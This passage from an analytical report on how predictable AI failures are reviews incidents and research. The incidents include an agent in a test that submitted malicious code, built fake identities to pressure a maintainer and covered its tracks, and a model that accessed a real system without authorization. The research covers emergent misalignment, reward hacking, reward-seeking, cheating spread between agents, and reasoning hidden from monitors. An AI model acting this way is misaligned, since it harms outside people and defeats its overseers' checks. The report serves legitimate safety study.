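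In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

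The failure occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), so it wasn't rare under these conditions. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The other five models never failed this way in 44 combined runs, but by the $3/n$ rule their average failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

AISI did not anticipate behavior this extensive or severe. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk of this acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Some agents also received a faulty prompt that made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means. The faulty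 prompt does not fully explain the behavior, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. A reader of those reports could have predicted that an agent with internet access might overstep its task, but the reports contained no forecast of fake identities or of a rate of one run in five.

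In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real computer system during a test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered this only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed the set containing this one. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious.

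Four incidents in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, whereas Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test was about one in five. The two rates come from different models under very different conditions, and in most of Anthropic's transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. The first rate would therefore have been useless for forecasting the result of AISI's test.

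Asking the model how it would behave would not have worked either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

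Forecasts that rely on a model's answers to questions about its conduct may be unreliable. Jones and colleagues noted this weakness in their multiple-choice tests, since a model's choices there may not match its behavior in open-ended work. The newer Claude models that AISI tested attacked less often, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could therefore reflect better behavior in general or only in tests.

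### Whether current methods would detect a higher risk

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It partly extrapolates from experience with its earlier models to conclude that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale and that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

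Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They attributed less of the low risk to safeguards or alignment training, so their assessment becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

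The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's doubt about detection affects how much a clean test result should reassure a developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially puts the chance of a severe hidden problem at 10%, and that its tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would detect such a problem 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they would detect it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Repeating the same tests may not lower it further, because if they missed a problem for lack of the right question, they will probably miss it again.

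## Behaviour that training carries into unrelated situations

Training can change how a model behaves in situations that seem unrelated to that training. Developers can miss these changes because they test for the problems they can imagine, usually in situations that resemble the training.

A model can keep its skill on new data but apply it to the wrong goal. Most of the failures described so far involved a loss of skill, as when the pneumonia classifier ranked patients less accurately in Indiana. A wrong goal can be harder to notice than lost skill, because a test of skill may show no decline.

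### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

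The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level, which they called goal misgeneralization. Getting the coin and going to the right end had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. The wall was a spurious feature that misdirected a whole course of action rather than a single answer.

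Someone who knew where the coins had been could have foreseen the risk. The agent became less likely to miss the coin as the researchers randomized its position more often in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. That was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level, which would have been hard to predict without running the experiment.

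In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for a more general rule by training agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and testing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features strongly influenced which goals the agents pursued in those environments. A forecaster using this result would have to measure salience before seeing what the agent does, because it is easy to call a feature salient once an agent has pursued it.

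### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In CoinRun, one can list the goals that fit the training data, but in February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an outcome that almost nobody had thought of. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on a small dataset of about 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

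The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The misaligned answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

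In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws in the code alone can't explain the effect. The effect depended on the assistant apparently deceiving the user.

The researchers also compared the model with a jailbroken one, which had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model accepted many more harmful requests but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse a direct request for harmful help while becoming more misaligned in open-ended conversation. A developer who checked only for refusals could therefore miss the misalignment.

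Before publishing, the team surveyed experts about what they expected. Edward Turner and colleagues, who studied the effect further in 2025, report that the survey showed the result was highly unexpected. This is good evidence that experts failed to foresee this result, but weaker evidence about how often training surprises them, because researchers are more likely to run such a survey when they already have a striking result.

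Experts had some earlier evidence from 2024, when two groups, one led by Carson Denison and the other by Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, found that models which learned reward hacking on some tasks also did it on others. Going from writing flawed code to hostility toward humans is a much larger change in behaviour.

### Why narrow training spreads

Later work showed that the effect did not depend on code or on GPT-4o. Turner and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They could also produce it with a very small change to the model. A rank-1 adapter leaves a matrix of parameters $W$ as it is and adds the product of two vectors:

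$$W' = W + uv^{\top}$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while $u$ and $v$ together contain only 10,000. An addition this small probably can't teach a model a whole new set of attitudes. More likely, it strengthens something the model already learned in pretraining.

In 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Miles Wang found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with toxic characters and became stronger in misaligned models. Artificially strengthening the pattern increased misalignment, and weakening it reduced misalignment. A possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning shifts it toward the kind most likely to have written the new examples.

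Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could work, with invented numbers. Suppose that one writer in a million is malicious, and that a malicious writer is ten times as likely as a careful one to supply code with a hidden flaw. After eight flawed examples, the odds that the writer is malicious have gone from one in a million to about $10^{8}/10^{6}$, or 100 to 1. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both kinds of writer are equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change. That matches the control with the security class. (Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and it changes a model gradually.)

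Training a model on insecure code may change its behaviour elsewhere because broad misalignment fits the examples as well as narrow misalignment does, with a smaller change to the parameters. Anna Soligo and colleagues produced narrow misalignment by training models to give bad advice in one field while penalizing any change in their answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training tends to produce broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules to find runs that fit the training data equally well but stayed better aligned overall. They found no strong examples.

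The explanation fits some later cases. It implies that training a model on other kinds of bad conduct should also make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Mia Taylor and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned models on harmless examples of reward hacking, and Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found it when a model learned to hack its rewards during reinforcement learning.

If misconduct spreads because it reveals something about the writer, telling the model during training that the conduct is acceptable should limit the spread. Several groups have tried this technique, called inoculation prompting, and found that it helps. But models trained this way can still behave undesirably in new situations.

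None of this amounts to a strong forecasting record. The researchers mostly looked for an effect and reported finding it, and a team that found nothing would have been less likely to publish. The explanation also predicts only the direction of the change, not whether a given dataset will produce 1% or 40% misaligned answers.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a detailed prediction. The misalignment they studied was broad, but it affected some questions much more than others. They found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. Fitting such a predictor presumably requires scores from a model that has already had that same fine-tuning, so it would be more useful for a second model than for the first.

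### Models that side with the grader

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem to CoinRun, with the grader in place of the wall. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two:

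1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Fine-tune one copy on invented documents which imply, for example, that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Fine-tune the other on documents that imply the reverse.
3. Give both copies a task that forces a choice between the two.
4. Measure how much their behavior differs. The more it follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

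The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize that it was being tested. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

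| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises on the earlier version, so the documents themselves seem to have made models more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to promises. Comparing two copies of a model given similar documents largely removes this effect.

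Later versions also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests, where the choice could be as trivial as which kind of quotation mark to use, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little during training. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular.

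Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training in one specific form of cheating was thus associated with a more general tendency to follow graders' preferences.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have been enough to find this. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions from the o3 line wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Training against the visible signs can make cheating harder to detect. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI lowered a model's reward when a monitor flagged cheating in its reasoning. Under strong optimization, models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. Someone who had correctly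 forecast a drop in visible cheating could therefore have wrongly concluded that the models were cheating less.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies scale up reinforcement learning, a forecast that can be tested on later models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no measurable increase. This early result counts against a simple version of the forecast, in which reinforcement learning always produces such an increase, though Olmo's training may have differed in length, variety or something else that matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

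### Equations for how traits spread

Predicting which traits reinforcement learning will strengthen requires a theory of how it selects among them. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of a model's outputs have some trait, such as checking the work or cheating on a test, and these outputs earn $g$ more reward on average than the rest. The average reward is then a constant plus $g\pi$.

It is easier to follow the logarithm of the odds, $L = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. A small increase in $L$ raises $\pi$ by $\pi(1-\pi)$ times as much, so it raises the average reward by $g\pi(1-\pi)$ times as much. Training moves the model in whatever direction increases reward, at a learning rate $\eta$. It raises the score of outputs with the trait and lowers the score of the others, which gives a factor of two:

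$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $t$ is training time, and $\kappa$ is a fitted constant that accounts for what this simple description leaves out. In words, a trait spreads if outputs that have it receive extra reward, and it spreads fastest when about half of the outputs have it.

| Share of outputs with the trait, $\pi$ | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi(1-\pi)$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

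A rare trait that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to double. A rewarded form of cheating could therefore stay almost invisible for most of a run and then spread quickly, and someone extrapolating from the first part of the run would see little sign of it.

The equation implies that a misbehaviour grows while $g$ is positive and shrinks if developers change the reward so that $g$ becomes negative. To forecast with it, someone has to name the trait and find it in the model's outputs. If the trait hasn't appeared yet, they have no estimate of $\pi$ or $g$.

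*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports 910 training runs with small models under 13 training settings. In every setting, the number of successful groups of attempts predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or attempts did. A formula fitted to the other settings could predict a left-out setting that lay between them, but it failed for settings outside their range, which had lower learning rates or new model sizes. A developer moving to a larger model would also be predicting outside the fitted range.

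Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have proposed a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can replace qualitative arguments with numbers. The theory predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

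A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps, and a strategy's weight grows by about 1% at each step where it succeeds. A trick that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.01. The general strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts at only 0.00001, but it works in every environment. With more environments, each trick is reinforced at fewer steps, while the general strategy is still reinforced at all 1,000.

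| Number of environments | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weight of the general strategy, relative to a trick | 0.001 | 0.15 | 1.8 | 8 |

All these numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the especially slow start of rare traits. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. With enough variety, reward-seeking dominated by the end, no matter how rare it was at the start. The boundary between the conditions where it dominated and those where it didn't was close to a power law.

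More variety in training can remove one unintended goal while strengthening another. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the wall made the agent pursue the right goal, because running to the wall no longer earned the reward. Adding more environments doesn't separate the grader's judgment from the reward in this way, because the grader gives the reward in all of them.

Apollo Research reports checking the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction about variety but don't test it, because the later versions also had more training. A direct test would hold compute fixed, change only the number of environments, and measure reward-seeking in the finished models.

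### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can also carry over without any training, when one AI agent sees what another has done. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing code to match it.

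Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams whose shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. Testing single agents would therefore have predicted the model's behaviour in a team very poorly.

Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the analysis and a range for each expected result. The main article reports effect sizes but not how many results fell within their ranges, so readers can check the direction of the predictions more easily than their precision. Vaid predicted that acceptance would drive agents to copy a cheat, because it shows them what the group tolerates. As predicted, agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record showed it as accepted than when the record showed it as rejected, showed the acceptance as reversed, or gave no label (odds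 ratio 22). When the record also included one line reporting that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat was 68% instead of 96%, an odds ratio of about 11.

The same theory also implied, correctly, that an honest agent's warning would help least once the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

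Other results fit the theory less well. Most agents copied a cheat labeled as rejected, perhaps because it showed them code that passed the test. Agents also cheated about as often when they saw a message from the cheater recommending the method (53 of 84) as when they didn't (54 of 84).

Cheating also carried over to new problems, but only under some conditions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

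Small changes in wording had large effects even before any agent had seen a cheat. Of 68 single agents told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not given the sentence. A forecaster who knew the model, the task and the rule but not the wording could therefore be wrong about the rate of cheating by a factor of seven.

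The results also did not transfer between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found the opposite ordering with slightly older models, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. They caution that a low rate of copying can also mean that a model found the cheat hard to write. That explanation is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time.

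Cheating in the networks was at 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, and at 12% after the same number of rounds when they posted warnings.

### Warnings made in advance

Researchers had anticipated reward hacking. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts off its vision. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023 discussed models that pursue reward for its own sake. In 2025, METR reported that leading models were hacking their rewards.

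These warnings correctly described the kind of failure years in advance. They included no rates or dates, so nobody can score them like forecasts of benchmark results. But they showed researchers what to look for, and the experiments on o3 test the distinction made in those warnings. Emergent misalignment had no comparable warning, so the survey of experts is the strongest evidence that training can produce something specialists don't expect.

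Later work supports a more hopeful view. Within about a year, researchers could produce the effect with new datasets, reduce it by changing the prompt and partly predict which questions it would affect. Vaid correctly predicted what would make cheating spread between agents. But in each case someone had already seen the behavior, and the successful predictions were mostly about its direction. How often the behavior occurred varied with the model, the wording and the training settings, so a developer who trains a new model in a new way still has to measure the rate.

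## Whether failures are harder to predict than gains

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss before training finished, but developers mostly learn how often a new model misbehaves by measuring it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that this contrast makes large models risky to deploy. Their argument, made at Anthropic, has three premises:

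1. A model's overall performance improves predictably with the resources spent on training it.
2. Nobody can predict its specific abilities, outputs and failures in the same way.
3. Predictable performance attracts investment, while unpredictable behavior hides the consequences of deployment.

If all three are true, we should expect companies to deploy models faster than anyone can anticipate how the models will fail.

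### Overall performance

The first premise combines two claims. One is that loss falls smoothly with scale. This has held well for fixed training recipes, though the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found shows that trends over time can break. The other is that lower loss correlates with better average performance on many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues call this correlation loose, and reinforcement learning has since weakened it further by adding abilities that don't show up in the loss.

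In November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI's post links a loss of about 0.76 to the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news, but OpenAI published this link after the results. Yudkowsky's remark is a little unfair to outsiders, who could not have forecast in these terms before OpenAI released its losses. But forecasters who predicted dates instead also did badly on mathematics. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls that hardly anyone predicted the progress of neural networks from about 2012 onward, and that most AI experts missed it too.

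Yudkowsky's remark supports the second premise, since it implies that people can know the average without knowing the particulars. But the particulars it concerns are gains, so while it is evidence that averages are easier to predict than particulars, it doesn't show that gains are easier to predict than failures.

### How sudden changes add up to a smooth curve

Ganguli and colleagues compare the situation to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a mechanism that would produce this pattern in language models. They assume that predicting text takes a great many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used skills first. The share of text that needs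 the $k$-th most common skill follows a power law:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose the loss is $b$ on text that needs a skill the model lacks, and $a$ on text that needs a skill it has. A model with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the size of the model, so the part of the loss above $a$ falls as a power law in size.

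Here is a small example with $\alpha = 1$, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

| Skills learned | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Loss on text that needs the tenth skill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who had trained the first four models could forecast the fifth model's average loss quite accurately, but could not tell from the four identical results for the tenth skill that the fifth model would have it.

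To check that real networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits is odd or even. Average loss fell along a power law as networks and datasets grew, but networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least common.

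Language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models, and found that loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, while loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. But they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run for each size.

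*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how loss depends on model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. More recent evidence supports the general idea. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Conversely, *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes earlier work showing that an ability can appear suddenly even when the skills it combines improve smoothly, because the skills' success rates multiply.

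Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. In one version of their theory, a model learns a skill after seeing a fixed number of examples that use it, so a skill that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data. Such a forecast would require a list of skills and a way to count their uses, and the methods for both are still crude. The theory does not distinguish useful skills from harmful ones, so it gives no reason to expect either kind to be less predictable.

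### Specific abilities and failures

Ganguli and colleagues use three-digit addition as an example of a capability gain that was hard to predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Scoring only fully correct answers makes such jumps look more sudden, but a developer who needed correct sums would still have had trouble predicting the 80%.

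The failures they measured themselves were more regular. The toxicity of text generated by their models rose smoothly with model size. In another experiment, they gave models descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. They think nobody should use language models for this, and chose it as a flagrant example of a harmful ability that developers might not anticipate. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score used on the same defendants. When the prompt included race, the model's false positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.92.

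This bias also increased smoothly with model size, starting at around 12 billion parameters. Someone who had measured it in a few models could have reasonably guessed its level in a larger one. Thinking to test for it was harder, since the developers had not built the models to predict crime.

### Four forecasters

To compare gains and failures at the same level of detail, we can imagine four forecasters who each predict one quantity in this table for a model that has not been trained yet.

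| | Average | Single case |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Mean score on 1,000 tasks | Score on one named task, such as three-digit addition |
| Failures | Mean accuracy over 1,000 distribution shifts | Rate of one named failure, such as false alarms at a particular hospital |

Comparing a mean task score with a named failure makes failures look much harder to predict. A fairer comparison stays within one column.

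There is good evidence that gains are easier to predict for a benchmark's overall score than for its individual tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute, and its predictions of the overall score were off by an average of 6 percentage points. A later summary of the paper gives an average error of 18 points for individual tasks. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but some had much larger ones.

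Averaging removes the errors peculiar to each task and keeps the errors that all tasks share. Suppose each forecast has a shared error with a standard deviation of 6 points and an independent one with a standard deviation of 17. The typical error is then

$$\sqrt{6^2 + 17^2} \approx 18 \text{ points for one task}, \qquad \sqrt{6^2 + \tfrac{17^2}{1000}} \approx 6 \text{ points for the mean of 1,000}$$

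The same is true of distribution shifts. Averaging over 1,000 hospitals evens out the peculiarities of each one, but it can't correct an assumption that is wrong at all of them.

Some of the error in forecasts for single tasks comes from the tests rather than the forecasts. A comment on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* notes that results for individual subjects in a large exam are extremely noisy. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about five points. Averages aren't always easier to predict, however. The research institute Ai2 used models with at most 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion. It found that HellaSwag and a test called Jeopardy were each more predictable than averages over many tasks.

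Nobody seems to have tested forecasts across 1,000 real shifts. The closest evidence is the estimates based on agreement between networks, which were off by an average of 2.9 points across seven shifts. Those estimates were easier to make than forecasts, because the networks already existed and the researchers had unlabeled examples of the new data. Still, these results give no reason to think average accuracy under shift is much harder to forecast than average gains.

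In single cases, whether a failure seems harder to predict than a gain depends partly on how error is measured. Suppose one forecaster predicts a score of 50% on a task and the model gets 68%. Another predicts that a failure will occur in 0.1% of uses, and it occurs in 0.5%. The score forecast is off by 18 percentage points and the failure forecast by 0.4. As ratios, the score is off by a factor of less than 1.4 and the failure rate by a factor of five. Both measures are valid, but people who worry about rare failures usually need the ratio, because a failure that is five times as common as predicted will affect about five times as many people.

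A forecast of a model's success rate on a test is also a forecast of its failure rate, since a model that is right 99% of the time is wrong 1% of the time. Failure is therefore not inherently harder to predict than success. If the failures people care about are harder to predict, the reason must be something that often accompanies them, such as rarity or a change in the data.

Methods exist for predicting specific capability gains and specific failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method by Snell and colleagues that fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes the ability appear at lower levels of general capability. This let them predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Forecasts of rare harmful answers extend across about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. These ranges are not directly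 comparable, since one measures training compute and the other measures queries. Both methods require someone to specify the ability or failure in advance.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested both a gain and a failure in 18 open models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, that planned actions for a robot. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, and knowing a model's size would have helped predict it. Safety intention, a measure of how safely the models constructed their plans, ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%, so a guess of 47% would have been within 10 points for every model, regardless of size.

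The overall share of safe plans was roughly the product of the two measures, so it can rise even if safety intention does not. If safety intention stays at 50% while the share of workable plans rises from 50% to 100%, the share of safe plans rises from 25% to 50%. It then stops rising because every plan already works, so a forecaster who extended the trend would overestimate the later share of safe plans.

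The table of forecasters also compares failures under distribution shift with gains that involve no shift. Toxicity on a fixed set of prompts is a failure without a shift, and it followed a smooth trend. Benchmark scores have poorly predicted usefulness in real work, which is a gain under a shift. When the gains and failures being compared have the same level of detail and are alike in whether they involve a shift, the evidence for a general difference in predictability is weak.

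### Reasons a difference might remain

Developers know more about their next training run than about how the resulting model will be used, because they choose the network, the data and the amount of compute, while hospitals and other users determine the inputs. This makes gains easier to predict than failures over short periods. The difference shrinks over longer periods, because forecasters then also have to guess future training methods and budgets. Developers can also sample the conditions of use, as OpenAI does when it replays recent conversations, but this works only if future users resemble recent ones.

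Another reason is that some people look for failures on purpose, so a forecast that accounts for them has to cover the worst input they can find. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found inputs that made the game discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method that Jones and colleagues use to forecast the worst query. They used it to forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times (1.8 orders of magnitude) too low for a set of 2,050. One cause of such errors is a dangerous kind of input that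 is too rare to appear in the small test. If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the results on rare ones.

But the harder attackers search, the safer it is to predict that someone will find a weakness. If one attempt in 10,000 works and attempts are independent, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Users and developers also search for the best a model can do, by trying new prompts, tools and training, so forecasting a model's highest possible performance poses a similar problem. However, people who find a new use often publicize it, while attackers have reason to keep a weakness secret.

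Developers also choose how to measure gains, then work to improve their scores on those measures. They can favor benchmarks with regular trends, and if a score falls short of the forecast, they can spend more until it reaches it. Gains may therefore seem predictable partly because developers work to meet the forecasts. However, developers could also choose how to measure failures and work to meet forecasts for those measures.

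Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small part and a large part, used the small part to forecast the highest risks in the large part, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. To keep the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, they used only adjustments that lowered an input's risk. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly eight. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14. The largest language models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. The method still requires a named failure and a way to score how close the model comes to it.

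There is no complete list of either failures or gains, and Ganguli and colleagues note that people may be unaware of most of what a model can do. But predicting failures can be the more demanding task, even when each failure is quite predictable. An investor can do well by foreseeing the average gain, even if many individual abilities come as a surprise, whereas a safety team may have to foresee every serious failure. If there are 100 possible failures and the team has an independent 95% chance of foreseeing each one, its chance of foreseeing all of them is only 0.6%.

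The historical record may also make failures look less predictable than they are, because developers often fix the ones they foresee. Suppose a model would have 100 kinds of failure, of which its developer foresees 80 and fixes 75 before release. Users then encounter the remaining 25 kinds, of which the developer foresaw only 5. Someone who looked only at those 25 would conclude that the developer foresaw 20% of failures rather than 80%.

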